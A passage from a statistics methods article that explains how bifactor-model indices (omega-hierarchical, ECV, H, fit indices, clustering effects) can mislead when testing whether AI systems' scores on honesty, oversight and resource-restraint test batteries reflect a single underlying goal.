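| 3 groups of 12 tests | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 6 groups of 3 tests | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 12 groups of 3 tests | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Every test depends equally on G in all five batteries. ECV is 0.50 in each battery, while omega-hierarchical ranges from 0.64 to 0.88.

New kinds of test raise it much more than extra tests of the same kinds. With k groups of three such tests, the general factor contributes 2.25k² to the variance of the total score, the group factors contribute 2.25k and the unique parts contribute 1.5k. Dividing through by 2.25k gives

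omega-hierarchical = k / (k + 1.67)

which approaches 1 as the number of groups grows. With only three groups, adding more tests to each removes the noise but leaves the group factors in place, and omega-hierarchical can never exceed 0.75.

Omega-hierarchical should rise with the number of groups, because a total over twelve kinds of conduct is a better measure of G than a total over three. But this makes it a poor measure of how much the supposed goal matters to any one kind of conduct. In the most extreme of Reise and colleagues' cases, 36 tests in twelve groups had general loadings of 0.3 and group loadings of 0.6. Omega-hierarchical was 0.67, even though ECV was 0.20 and G accounted for only 9 percent of the variance of each test. Alignment batteries often have thirty or more tests, so we should expect a high omega-hierarchical from them even if the general factor is weak.

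*unidim*, a paper on measuring whether a battery has a single factor, proposes an index called u as a partial remedy. In simulations and on 45 personality and ability measures, u was less sensitive than omega-hierarchical and alpha to the number of items, and more sensitive to whether there was one factor.

### Construct replicability and factor scores

An equally weighted total isn't the only way to measure G. A laboratory could give the honesty tests more weight because they depend on G most. Construct replicability, or H, estimates how well a factor can be measured with the best possible weights:

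H = 1 / (1 + 1/s), where s is the sum over tests of aᵢ² / (1 − aᵢ²)

Each term in s is the ratio of the variance in a test that G explains to the variance it doesn't. In the example, each honesty test contributes 1.08, each oversight test 0.46 and each resource test 0.19. These terms sum to 5.17, which gives an H of 0.84.

H is never lower than the square of the highest loading, so one or two very strong tests can produce a good value on their own. Rodriguez, Reise and Haviland, quoted by O'Connor, give the example of five items with loadings of 0.80, 0.80, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. H is about 0.80, but the first two items essentially define the factor. They warn that very high loadings can come from asking the same question repeatedly. A battery with two nearly identical shutdown tests could have the same problem.

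The formula also assumes that the tests are correlated only through G, which is false when there are group factors. When the group factors in the example are taken into account, the best weighted score has a squared correlation with G of 0.76, not 0.84. The square root of 0.76, 0.87, is the factor determinacy index, which is the correlation between estimated factor scores and the factor itself. O'Connor cites a recommendation to use factor scores only when this index exceeds 0.90. By that standard, the laboratory shouldn't rank its systems by their estimated scores on G, even though H seems acceptable.

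### Cronbach's alpha does not test for one factor

The most widely reported reliability statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which needs no factor model at all. For standardized scores it depends on two numbers, the count of tests k and their average correlation r:

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If all the tests load equally on one factor and nothing else links them, r is the squared loading, and alpha, omega-total and omega-hierarchical are all equal. People who treat a high alpha as evidence of a single factor are assuming what they want to show.

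Alpha is high for any long enough battery whose tests have a positive average correlation. Five tests with an average correlation of 0.2 have an alpha of 0.56, and 37 tests with the same average have an alpha of 0.90. The same average could also come from a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of tests, or entirely from strong correlations within a few unrelated groups.

Zinbarg and colleagues simulated the second case, with four group factors and no general factor. Tests correlated at 0.5 within a group and 0 between groups, so the true omega-hierarchical was zero. Alpha averaged 0.53 with 12 tests and 0.69 with 20. By the formula, alpha would be 0.84 with 40 such tests, which most readers would take as a sign of a coherent scale.

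In the nine-test example, the average correlation is 0.39, omega-hierarchical is 0.69, alpha is 0.85, and omega-total is 0.91. A real questionnaire had nearly the same alpha and omega-total but a much weaker general factor. *Motor action observation evaluation questionnaire* (2026), a study of people with and without chronic low back pain, reports an alpha of 0.85 and an omega-total of 0.915, but an omega-hierarchical of 0.548 and an ECV of 0.441. An analyst who had only alpha and omega-total couldn't have distinguished the questionnaire from the laboratory's nine-test battery.

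Loadings on the first principal component are no better for estimating omega-hierarchical. Zinbarg and colleagues put these loadings into the omega-hierarchical formula for a 12-test battery with a weak general factor, and the estimates averaged 0.91 when the true value was 0.34. Most AI studies of conduct have only the first component, so they can't reliably estimate omega-hierarchical from its loadings.

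### Published rules of thumb

The best-known cutoffs come from Reise and colleagues' 2013 study. When PUC is above 0.80, they consider the strength of the general factor less important. When PUC is below 0.80, they suggest an ECV above 0.60 and an omega-hierarchical above 0.70 as "tentative benchmarks". People misquote these conditions. Dominguez-Lara and Rodriguez, for example, give the two thresholds for a PUC above 0.80.

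Researchers often fit a one-factor model to a battery that also has group factors, then use the factor to predict something else. Reise and colleagues studied when this does little harm. They built 120 bifactor models, varying the size of the loadings and the number and size of the groups. In each, G had a true correlation of 0.50 with an outside variable. They then fitted a one-factor model to the tests and recorded the estimated correlation. They treated 0.45, an error of 10 percent, as the lowest acceptable estimate.

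With nine tests in three groups and all loadings at 0.5, the one-factor model gave an estimate of exactly 0.45. With general loadings of 0.3 and group loadings of 0.6, the estimate was 0.35, but it was 0.45 when those same loadings were spread over twelve groups of three tests. So an ECV of 0.50 was enough with three groups, and 0.20 was enough with twelve. ECV, PUC and their interaction accounted for 94 percent of the variation in the estimates, and adding omega-hierarchical explained little more.

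Researchers can use these benchmarks to judge when it is safe to ignore group factors, but not to test whether a general factor exists, because all 120 models contained one, with loadings of at least 0.3. The models were also simpler than real batteries, with groups of equal size, no test in two groups and no sampling error. Reise and colleagues asked for more work on a wider range of conditions.

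Other researchers use different numbers:

- Rodriguez, Reise and Haviland (2016) consider the bias slight, and the common variance essentially due to one factor, when ECV and PUC are both above 0.70.
- *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the German WISC-V for Clinical Interpretability*, a study of a children's intelligence test, repeats a recommendation that omega-hierarchical should be near 0.75 and not below 0.50.
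- *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* (2026) required an omega-hierarchical of at least 0.80 together with an ECV of at least 0.70, and treated both as heuristics and not decision rules.

The same data can pass one rule and fail another. Dominguez-Lara and Rodriguez calculated an omega-hierarchical of 0.806, an ECV of 0.631 and a PUC of 0.714 for a published study of students' engagement with school. These values meet Reise and colleagues' benchmarks, but the ECV is below the 0.70 that the 2016 rule requires. The nine-test example misses both of Reise and colleagues' thresholds, with an ECV of 0.52 and an omega-hierarchical of 0.69, but its omega-hierarchical is well above the 0.50 minimum.

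### Negative loadings

Omega-hierarchical adds the general-factor loadings before squaring, so a negative loading offsets a positive one. ECV and H square each loading first, so its sign doesn't affect them.

If the laboratory forgot to reverse-score its resource tests, their general loadings would be −0.40. The sum of the general loadings would drop from 5.04 to 2.64 and omega-hierarchical from 0.69 to 0.38, but ECV would still be 0.52 and H still 0.84. The low omega-hierarchical would be due to the scoring mistake, and reversing the tests would correct it.

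A negative loading means something different when the test was scored correctly. Suppose the laboratory decided in advance that a goal of gaining influence should make systems take more resources, scored the tests accordingly, and found that the systems with the most G took the fewest. That result contradicts the hypothesis, but the large loading would still raise ECV and H, suggesting a strong general factor. Some software hides the contradiction by automatically reversing any test with a negative general loading before calculating omega-hierarchical. Researchers testing for a goal should turn that option off and report the signs.

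### How uncertain the estimates are

The loadings in the example are exact because they were made up. Real loadings are estimates, and so is everything calculated from them.

Estimates of omega-hierarchical depend on the method used, so a report should name the version. The software that O'Connor documents offers seven versions, which differ in how they find the general factor. O'Connor favors one that starts from the Schmid–Leiman solution and repeatedly rotates toward a pattern taken from the data, because it came closest to the true value under most conditions in a simulation by other researchers.

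Sample size matters more. Zinbarg and colleagues simulated a 16-item anxiety questionnaire whose true omega-hierarchical was 0.64. Estimates from a directly fitted bifactor model averaged 0.42 with 50 respondents (standard deviation 0.21) and 0.56 with 200 respondents (standard deviation 0.09). The OpenAI battery has 13 systems and Petrova and Burden's has 24.

Small samples can also produce an apparent general factor when none exists. In some of Zinbarg and colleagues' simulations without a general factor, a higher-order model gave an omega-hierarchical of 0.28 or more. In one that gave 0.36, three tests from the same group had "general" loadings of 0.82, 0.72 and 0.82, and no other test had one above 0.20, so the software had labeled a group factor as general. Zinbarg and colleagues advise checking the general loadings before calculating omega-hierarchical, and setting it to zero when only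 a small subset of the tests has substantial ones.

Kelley and Pornprasertmanit (2016) recommend the bootstrap for interval estimates, based on three large simulation studies. The analyst draws rows from the table at random, with replacement, until the new table is as long as the old one, then recalculates omega-hierarchical and repeats the process thousands of times. The simplest interval is the middle 95 percent of the results. With 13 systems, a resampled table would contain about eight different systems on average, which is very few for fitting a bifactor model. The bootstrap also treats the rows as independent, which is wrong for several versions of one company's system.

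### What would count as one dominant factor

By the weakest standard, a general factor is dominant if it explains more variance than all the group factors combined, so that ECV is above 0.50. A more demanding standard would combine the strictest published rules, which require an ECV of at least 0.70 and an omega-hierarchical of at least 0.80. For the factor to be interpreted as a goal, every kind of test should also load clearly on it in the direction predicted beforehand, and the interval around ECV should stay above 0.50. In a large battery, ECV should be given more weight than omega-hierarchical, because omega-hierarchical would be high in any case.

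These numbers come from work on questionnaires for people, and they don't transfer easily to AI systems, partly because all of the statistics depend on which systems are tested. Take the battery of nine tests with every loading at 0.5, where ECV is 0.50 and omega-hierarchical is 0.64. Suppose the laboratory tests a more varied set of systems, in which the variance of G is twice as large and nothing else has changed. ECV rises to 0.67 and omega-hierarchical to 0.78. The battery now passes both of Reise and colleagues' benchmarks instead of failing both, although each test depends on the supposed goal exactly as it did before. Psychologists can limit this problem by sampling from a defined population, such as ten-year-olds in Germany, but there is no agreed population of AI systems to sample from.

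The other reason is that the existing cutoffs concern bias in a correlation, and a cutoff for goals would have to be based on systems whose goals are known. Researchers could train some systems to hold one goal at different strengths, train others to have several unrelated quirks, and give all of them the same battery. If ECV reliably separated the two sets, the value that separated them best would be a defensible cutoff for that battery. Bernaards, in *Bifactor Rotation and Reliability Coefficients*, the guide to another software package, recommends treating omega-hierarchical and omega-total as "aids to thinking" and not as decision procedures, and at present they can't be more than that for AI systems.

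## Why fit indices tend to favor the bifactor model

When researchers fit a bifactor model and its rivals to the same data, the bifactor model nearly always fits best. Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2019), in *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?*, collected 56 studies that had compared it with the correlated-factors model on data about mental disorders. It came out ahead in 95 percent of them. In research on intelligence it has beaten the higher-order model in more than 90 percent of direct comparisons, as Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024) note in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*

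Simulations show that the bifactor model often gets better fit indices than competing models even when no factor acts directly on every test. A laboratory that got the same result on its behavioral battery therefore could not conclude from fit alone that one goal acts directly on every test.

### How the indices penalize extra loadings

Chi-square is a measure of the mismatch between the observed correlations and those a factor model implies, multiplied by the number of systems. If the model is correct, chi-square is on average about equal to its degrees of freedom. Extra loadings can only lower chi-square, so most other fit indices add some penalty for them.

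- The comparative fit index (CFI) takes the amount by which chi-square exceeds its degrees of freedom, divides it by the same amount for a model in which no tests correlate, and subtracts the result from 1.
- The Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) makes a similar comparison using the ratio of chi-square to degrees of freedom.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the square root of the excess chi-square per degree of freedom and per system, so 0 is best.
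- The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical gap between an observed correlation and the implied one. Goretzko (2023), in *Evaluating model fit of measurement models in confirmatory factor analysis*, describes it as a measure of bad fit, with 0 for perfect reproduction.
- Akaike's information criterion (AIC) amounts to chi-square plus 2 for every estimated number, and lower is better.
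- The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 with the natural logarithm of the number of systems.

These definitions determine how far chi-square must fall before an extra loading improves each index.

| Index | Required fall in chi-square per extra loading |
|---|---|
| SRMR | No penalty, so any closer match counts |
| CFI | More than 1 |
| TLI and RMSEA | More than the current ratio of chi-square to degrees of freedom, which is about 1 if the factor model fits |
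| AIC | More than 2 |
| BIC | More than 6.2 with 500 systems, or 3.2 with 24 |

*Are Fit Indices Biased in Favor of Bi-Factor Models* (Morgan, Hodge and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of CFI's penalty for extra parameters. In one simulated dataset with 12 tests, the higher-order model had a chi-square of 63.9 on 50 degrees of freedom. The baseline model, which assumes the tests are uncorrelated, had 4717.3 on 66, so the higher-order model's CFI was 1 − 13.9/4651.3 = 0.997. A bifactor model with the same chi-square would have only 42 degrees of freedom, and its CFI would be 0.995.

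A penalty of 1 per loading is very small, because an unnecessary loading lowers chi-square by about 1 on average by fitting noise. In the nine-test example, the bifactor model has six more loadings than the higher-order model. If all six are unnecessary, chi-square falls by more than 6 in about 42 percent of samples, which is enough to raise CFI unless it is already at its maximum. It falls by more than 12, the AIC penalty, in about 6 percent of samples. With 500 systems, the BIC penalty is 37, and noise almost never lowers chi-square by that much.

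### What one small cross-loading does

Real tests rarely measure only one thing. Suppose one of the laboratory's three oversight tests asks the system to report its own mistakes to a supervisor. This is partly a test of honesty, so it has a cross-loading, meaning a loading on the factor of another group. Let the cross-loading be 0.2, and let everything else in the higher-order example stay the same. Substituting the equations for the two group-level factors gives

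x = 0.8F₂ + 0.2F₁ + u

= 0.8(0.7G + d₂) + 0.2(0.9G + d₁) + u

= 0.74G + 0.8d₂ + 0.2d₁ + u

The test's general loading has risen from 0.56 to 0.74 because G now affects it through honesty as well as oversight. Its loading on the oversight group factor is still 0.57, so the ratio of its general loading to its oversight loading is 1.30. The ratio for the other oversight tests is 0.98, and this difference breaks the proportionality constraint. The test also has a loading of 0.09 on the honesty group factor.

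The effect on the correlations is easiest to see by comparing this test with an ordinary oversight test.

| Correlation with | Ordinary oversight test | Test with the cross-loading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each honesty test | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.40 |
| Another oversight test | 0.64 | 0.74 | 1.16 |
| Each resource test | 0.22 | 0.30 | 1.32 |

In a higher-order model, the two tests can differ only in how strongly they load on the oversight factor, so all three ratios have to be equal. The ratios are 1.40, 1.16 and 1.32, so no set of loadings can reproduce them. The best fit raises the correlation between the honesty and oversight factors from 0.63 to about 0.71 and the test's loading to about 0.97, and it still fits several correlations badly. A bifactor model only requires the first and last ratios, 1.40 and 1.32, to be equal, since G alone produces the correlations between groups. The group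 loadings can account for the second ratio.

With 500 systems, the expected results are approximately these:

| | Higher-order model | Bifactor model |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | 24 | 18 |
| Chi-square | 40 | 18 |
| CFI | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| RMSEA | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Both factor models pass the usual cutoffs, which Greene and colleagues give as a CFI above 0.95 and an RMSEA below 0.06. Every index except BIC favors the bifactor model. AIC favors it because chi-square falls by 22, which exceeds the penalty of 12 for its extra parameters. But the data came from a higher-order structure in which G has no direct effect on any test. Someone reading the table would probably conclude, wrongly, that the supposed goal acts on conduct directly, when the bifactor model fits better because one oversight test also measures a little honesty.

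More data makes this worse, because the mismatch caused by the cross-loading grows in proportion to the number of systems, while the AIC penalty stays at 12 and the BIC penalty grows only logarithmically. In this example, the bifactor model has the lower AIC on average above about 200 systems, and the lower BIC above about 1,100. At 156 systems, the size of the largest AI table described so far, the bifactor model would have the lower AIC in more than a third of samples, compared with 6 percent if there were no cross-loading. A real battery would probably have several cross-loadings.

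### What the simulations found

Murray and Johnson (2013), in *The limitations of model fit in comparing the bi-factor versus higher-order models*, first tested this idea on simulated data. They created three datasets of 500 people each, based on 21 cognitive tests with a higher-order structure. One dataset followed the structure exactly. The second also had three cross-loadings of 0.2 and six correlated residuals of 0.1, which are links between the unique parts of two tests. The third had six cross-loadings of 0.2 and ten correlated residuals of 0.1 or 0.2. Murray and Johnson then fitted a higher-order model and a bifactor model to the data, neither of which included cross-loadings or correlated residuals.

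CFI, RMSEA and SRMR were identical for both factor models in the first dataset, but the bifactor model fitted better in the other two. Morgan and colleagues point out that the study used only one dataset per condition, so nobody can tell how much of the result was sampling error.

Morgan and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples per condition, with 200 or 800 people, ten or twelve tests in four groups, and parameters taken from published studies of cognitive ability. They included no cross-loadings or correlated residuals. In the twelve-test conditions where the true structure was higher-order, models often tied on CFI. When one model had the best CFI, it was the bifactor model 57 percent of the time and the higher-order model 18 percent. The higher-order model never had the best SRMR, which has no penalty for extra parameters, but it always had the best BIC.

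BIC, though, favored the higher-order model even when the true structure was a bifactor model with twelve tests, selecting it in 99 percent of samples of 200 and 91 percent of samples of 800. A laboratory that relied on BIC with fewer than 200 systems would probably reject a bifactor model even if it were correct.

The indices did much better when the true structure was a correlated-factors model. With 800 people and twelve tests, when CFI, TLI, RMSEA or SRMR favored a single model, it was the correlated-factors model at least 99 percent of the time. Morgan and colleagues attribute this to the unequal correlations between their four factors, which a single general factor could not reproduce. Greene and colleagues' study had only three groups of tests, which is generally too few for the correlations between them to count against a general factor.

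Greene and colleagues' simulations are the most relevant to a general goal factor, because their true structure had no general factor at all. They based it on a survey of psychiatric symptoms, with eleven measures in three correlated groups. They added one complication at a time, at a strength of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and generated 500 samples for each of 180 conditions, with between 500 and 40,000 people. These are the results for symptom counts when the complication had a strength of 0.5:

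| Complication left out of the fitted models | RMSEA and TLI | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mostly tied | Correlated-factors model at every sample size |
| One cross-loading | Bifactor model at every sample size | Bifactor model from 10,000 people |
| One correlated residual between tests in different groups | Bifactor model at every sample size | Bifactor model from 2,000 people |
| One correlated residual within a group | Correlated-factors model | Correlated-factors model, except in large samples |

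Without complications, the bifactor model reproduced the true correlations exactly, even though its general factor did not exist. The correlated-factors model fit no better. Its AIC was lower by 16 and its BIC by 55.26, but these differences are only the penalties for the bifactor model's eight extra loadings with 1,000 people.

The kind of complication mattered as much as its strength. A cross-loading or a residual link between groups changes the correlations between groups, and the general loadings can adjust to absorb much of the change. A residual link within one group leaves those correlations unchanged, so the general factor has much less to absorb. Within-group links can still lead BIC to favor the bifactor model, however. Yang, Spirtes and colleagues (2017), in *Finding Pure Sub-Models for Improved Differentiation of Bi-Factor and Second-Order Models*, simulated 24 tests with a true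 higher-order structure and samples of 500. With three residual links inside groups, BIC switched to the bifactor model once the links were stronger than about 0.3. Adding more links strengthened this preference.

The one warning sign was that almost 8 percent of the bifactor models in Greene and colleagues' study failed to converge, meaning the software found no stable solution. Less than 0.01 percent of the correlated-factors models failed in this way. A laboratory should report such failures instead of adjusting the bifactor model until it converges.

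### Is the index biased, or is the constraint false?

Gignac (2016) proposed a different explanation: the higher-order model fits worse because it imposes the proportionality constraint, which real tests violate. The bifactor model's better fit would then be justified. Gignac's simulations showed that the higher-order model's misfit is strongly related to the size of the violation. Molenaar (2016), in *On the Distortion of Model Fit*, replied that this pattern is expected whenever a factor model imposes a false constraint, and isn't specific to the comparison between higher-order and bifactor models.

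Mansolf and Reise (2017), in *When and why the second-order and bifactor models are distinguishable*, supplied the mathematics that connects the two accounts. A higher-order model implies certain tetrad constraints, which are equalities between products of correlations, that a bifactor model does not. In the nine-test example, one of them requires that

(cross-loading test with honesty test) × (two ordinary oversight tests) = (ordinary oversight test with honesty test) × (cross-loading test with ordinary oversight test)

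The left side is 0.56 × 0.64 = 0.36 and the right side is 0.40 × 0.74 = 0.30. Mansolf and Reise proved that we can tell the two factor models apart only to the extent that the data violate these constraints. A true bifactor structure violates them when its loadings aren't proportional. A true higher-order structure also violates them when it has cross-loadings or correlated residuals that the fitted model leaves out, and chi-square and BIC then favor the bifactor model even though it is wrong.

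Gignac is right that the constraint fails, but Murray and Johnson are right that this doesn't establish a bifactor structure. For Thurstone's nine ability tests, the bifactor model improved chi-square by 13.98 with six extra loadings. That improvement is consistent with either account, and an analyst has to know why the constraint fails to choose between them.

The correlations are a poor guide to why the bifactor model fits better. Suppose a second laboratory has an oversight test that G does affect directly, with a general loading of 0.74, a group loading of 0.57, and no cross-loading. This test would correlate with the honesty tests at 0.53, compared with 0.56 for the test with the cross-loading, and all its other correlations would be the same. Reliably telling the two cases apart would take roughly 10,000 systems, even with a statistical test aimed at this difference. Reading the oversight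 test's items would be a better approach. If one of them requires a system to report its own mistakes, the cross-loading is the simpler explanation.

Kan and colleagues tested whether fit indices are biased toward the bifactor model. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,425 people each from a higher-order model of an adult intelligence test with 15 subtests, then fitted both the correct higher-order model and a bifactor model. A chi-square difference test at the 5 percent level wrongly selected the bifactor model in 5.9 percent of datasets. AIC did so in 3.3 percent and BIC in none. They concluded that the indices are unbiased, and that mistakes arise when people rank several factor models by CFI or RMSEA, which measure how well a single model fits. They also pointed out that Murray and Johnson had compared two factor models that were both wrong.

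In real comparisons, however, every candidate model is probably wrong to some degree, because no factor model includes everything that links the tests. Kan and colleagues showed that the penalties in AIC and BIC work when one of the candidates is exactly right, but a laboratory can't assume that any of its candidates is exactly right for its test battery.

Kan and colleagues also generated data from a structure with no factors, in which the subtests influence one another directly, and the bifactor model again fit better than the higher-order model. They judged that this structure matches published intelligence-test results better than a true bifactor structure does, because a true bifactor structure would have produced nearly perfect fit and studies report only adequate fit. Something similar could happen in AI systems if training a system to be honest also made it more willing to accept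 correction, and that willingness made it less inclined to collect resources. The test battery would then appear to have a general factor even though no goal was behind it.

A similar dispute about models of mental disorders was largely about the word "bias". Bader and Moshagen (2022), in *No Probifactor Model Fit Index Bias*, argued that the indices in Greene and colleagues' simulations had worked properly because they identified the factor model closest to the data. Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2022), in *Model Fit Is a Fallible Indicator of Model Quality*, answered that researchers can still draw biased conclusions from indices that are mathematically correct. In their view, the indices' penalties depend on the number of loadings but not on how flexibly those loadings can adapt to different data, which is part of what they call fitting propensity.

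The two sides agree on the numbers, and their disagreement matters less for a goal hypothesis than it might seem. Bader and Moshagen's argument is about which factor model best reproduces the correlations, whereas whether a system has a goal is a question about what caused them. In Greene and colleagues' simulations, the model that best reproduced the correlations often contained a general factor that had no part in causing them.

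### Systems from the same developer

All the examples so far treat the systems as independent. But tables of AI systems often contain several versions from each developer, which share training data, safety methods and staff. Strauss and Preacher show in *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure* that clusters like these can produce a bifactor structure by themselves.

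In this setup, people belong to groups, such as students in schools. One factor accounts for differences between schools, and several correlated factors, none of them general, account for differences between students in the same school. An analyst who ignores the schools mixes both kinds of difference into one correlation matrix, and the school-level factor then looks like a general factor on which every student has a score.

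The same arithmetic applies to the laboratory's nine tests. Suppose half the variance of every test lies between developers and half between systems from the same developer. Suppose also that a single factor, such as how much each developer invests in safety training, accounts for 64 percent of the variance between developers. Within developers, suppose honesty, oversight and restraint are unrelated, and each accounts for 64 percent of the variance on its own tests.

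Two tests of different kinds correlate only through the developer factor, at 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32. Two tests of the same kind correlate at 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64. A bifactor model reproduces these correlations perfectly, with general and group loadings both equal to √0.32 = 0.57. ECV is 0.50 and omega-hierarchical is 0.69, almost the same as the 0.52 and 0.69 of the original example, which did have a general factor in every system. A laboratory couldn't tell the two cases apart by the size of either statistic.

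Strauss and Preacher's simulations had 24 tests in four groups and 7,500 people in 250 clusters. They varied the intraclass correlation, which is the share of a test's variance that lies between clusters. Here are the average loadings when the factors inside clusters correlated at 0.35 and the factors explained 64 percent of the variance at each level:

| Variance between clusters | General loading | Group loading | ECV |
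|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Increasing the differences between clusters was enough to raise ECV above 0.50, the weakest standard for a dominant factor. When the factors within clusters correlated at 0.70 and 30 percent of the variance was between clusters, the loadings were 0.71 on the general factor and 0.37 on the group factors. These loadings give an ECV of 0.79, which is above the 0.70 threshold that Rodriguez, Reise and Haviland set.

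The problem also occurs in real data. Strauss and Preacher analyzed mathematics and science scores for 8,074 American eighth-graders in 211 schools. Differences between schools accounted for 27 to 36 percent of the variance. A bifactor model that ignored the schools gave an omega-hierarchical of 0.93 and an ECV of 0.88. An analysis that separated the two levels found that mathematics and science were separate factors among students and merged into one only among schools, where they correlated at 0.99. Correcting the standard errors for clustering, a common precaution, didn't remove the false general factor, because the loadings still came from a correlation matrix that mixed the two levels.

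A general factor that exists only between developers could mean that some companies train their systems more carefully than others. It would not mean that a goal of varying strength links honesty, acceptance of oversight and restraint in individual systems, because a developer's most honest system would be no more likely than its others to accept oversight. If such a goal varied from system to system, these traits should also correlate among systems from the same developer. A laboratory can test for this by subtracting each developer's average from its systems' scores before computing the correlations.

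OpenAI's battery avoids differences between companies because all 13 systems come from one developer. Clusters could still form within it, for example if several systems were versions of the same base system or had gone through the same safety training. Strauss and Preacher's method of fitting separate factors at each level isn't practical with only 13 systems, and even a table of every major AI system would fall far short of the 250 clusters they simulated.

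## General factors whose meaning is unclear

Even a bifactor model that fits well can have loadings that contradict the theory behind it. In 2017, Michael Eid and three colleagues reviewed 82 studies that used bifactor models and found anomalous results in at least 50. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues argue that psychologists widely mistook repeated good fit for replication of a general factor of mental illness, even though its loadings differed markedly between studies.

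### Group factors that vanish

A group factor vanishes when its estimated variance is negative or close to zero, or when its loadings are too small to distinguish from zero. In *Exploring the Dimensionality of the Social Skills Improvement System*, a study of a social skills questionnaire, the bifactor model fit well (CFI = 0.961, RMSEA = 0.019), but the group factor for empathy and prosocial skills had a variance of 0.004.

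When a group factor vanishes, the general factor changes meaning. Heinrich, Geiser and colleagues (2021) showed this in *On the Meaning of the “P Factor” in Symmetrical Bifactor Models* with data from 450 people who answered nine questions, three each about sadness, low appetite and concentration problems. The bifactor model fit well (CFI = 0.999), but the three sadness questions had loadings of only 0.32, 0.11 and 0.21 on their group factor, none of them significant. Although all nine questions loaded on the general factor, people's scores on it correlated at 0.98 with their scores from a one-factor model of the sadness questions alone, which means the general factor measured sadness.

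This follows from the equation. If a sadness question's group loading is zero, its bifactor equation shrinks to

xᵢ = aᵢG + uᵢ

which is the one-factor model of sadness. Whatever explains everything the sadness questions have in common is the sadness factor, no matter how many other questions also depend on it.

The correlations between the groups indicate in advance which group factor is likely to vanish. Sadness correlated at 0.74 with concentration problems and at 0.52 with low appetite, and those two correlated at 0.40. The formula for second-order loadings gives

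γ² = 0.74 × 0.52 / 0.40 = 0.96

so a general factor takes 96 percent of the variance of sadness and leaves almost nothing for a group factor. The laboratory's honesty factor had a γ² of 0.81, which left it 19 percent.

The leftover variance can be negative. In one study that Heinrich and colleagues cite, thought disorders (such as mania and psychosis) correlated at 0.85 with internalizing problems (such as anxiety and depression) and at 0.58 with externalizing problems (such as drug use), while internalizing and externalizing problems correlated at 0.33 with each other. The formula gives 1.49, so the group factor for thought disorders would need a variance of −0.49. Avshalom Caspi and colleagues got an impossible estimate of this kind in an influential 2014 study of the general factor of mental illness, and dropped the group factor for thought disorders. According to Heinrich and colleagues,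 scores on the general factor in the resulting model correlated at 0.997 with scores on an ordinary thought-disorder factor.

### Irregular loadings

Tests of the same kind should load on their group factor in the same direction. Heinrich and colleagues describe a study in which generalized anxiety loaded 0.84 on the general factor and −0.34 on the group factor for distress. Major depression, the only other measure of distress, loaded 0.77 on the general factor and 0.36 on the distress factor. The general loadings alone imply a correlation of 0.65 between anxiety and depression, and the group loadings reduce it to 0.52. The distress factor therefore corrects the general factor's overestimate of this correlation and doesn't describe anything the two measures share.

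### General factors that change with the battery

Researchers who study mental illness rarely use the same set of measures, so their general factors differ. Heinrich and colleagues compare two studies that correlated the general factor with neuroticism. The correlation was 0.81 in the study where measures of depressed mood defined the general factor, and 0.43 in the one where measures of thought disorders defined it. *Going “Up” to Move Forward*, a paper on cognitive abilities in mental illness, adds that the group factors change too, because each is what remains after the general factor is removed.

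The laboratory could run into the same problem. Suppose it replaces its three resource tests with three sabotage tests. The honesty and oversight factors still correlate at 0.63, but sabotage correlates at 0.35 with honesty and at 0.45 with oversight, the reverse of the pattern for resources. The γ² for honesty falls from 0.81 to 0.63 × 0.35 / 0.45 = 0.49. The general loading of each honesty test falls from 0.72 to 0.56, and that of each oversight test rises from 0.56 to 0.72, even though every system's scores on these six tests are the same as before.

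### The argument about interchangeable groups

Eid and his colleagues argued in 2017 that researchers should expect such results because most batteries don't meet a condition the bifactor model requires.

1. A factor has a clear meaning only if it is defined by a random experiment, meaning that researchers can say what they drew at random and from where.
2. Researchers can define a general factor this way if they draw people at random and then draw groups of measurements at random from some universe of groups. For example, they might pick random situations in a person's life and ask several questions about mood in each. The general factor is then the person's average mood over all situations, and the group factors are deviations in particular situations.
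3. Groups drawn in this way are interchangeable. Another random set of situations would measure the same general factor, and all the groups should correlate about equally.
4. Most batteries consist of groups that researchers picked deliberately. Replacing sadness with low appetite changes what the battery measures, and there is no universe of groups to average over.
5. A bifactor model of such a battery assumes a sampling process that never took place, so anomalies are to be expected.

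The argument is weakest in its step from the general factor's meaning to the results. A group factor vanishes because the correlations between groups are unequal. If three groups all correlated at 0.5, every γ² would be 0.5 and every group factor would keep half of its variance. Hand-picked groups often have unequal correlations, but not always unequal enough to cause this, and none of the laboratory's group factors vanishes. Heinrich and colleagues accept this, but they treat interchangeability as a conceptual matter on which the data can only hint. In their view, a general factor from hand-picked groups has no clear meaning even when every loading looks reasonable. The same objection applies to the general factor in a higher-order model.

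### The bifactor-(S−1) model

The alternative that Eid and his colleagues proposed leaves out one group factor. S stands for the number of groups, so the model has S − 1 group factors. The group without one is the reference group. If the laboratory chooses resources, the equations are

resource test: xᵢ = aᵢG + uᵢ

honesty test: xᵢ = aᵢG + bᵢS₁ + uᵢ

oversight test: xᵢ = aᵢG + bᵢS₂ + uᵢ

S₁ and S₂ are uncorrelated with G but may correlate with each other. G is now restraint in taking resources, the factor behind the resource tests. It is "general" only in the sense that all nine tests may load on it.

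The loadings follow from the correlations between the groups. Restraint correlates at 0.45 with the honesty factor, so

F₁ = 0.45G + d₁

x = 0.8F₁ + u = 0.36G + 0.8d₁ + u

Standardizing d₁, as in the Schmid–Leiman transformation, gives a group loading of 0.8 × √(1 − 0.45²) = 0.71. The same steps give an oversight test a general loading of 0.28 and a group loading of 0.75. The resource tests keep their loading of 0.80.

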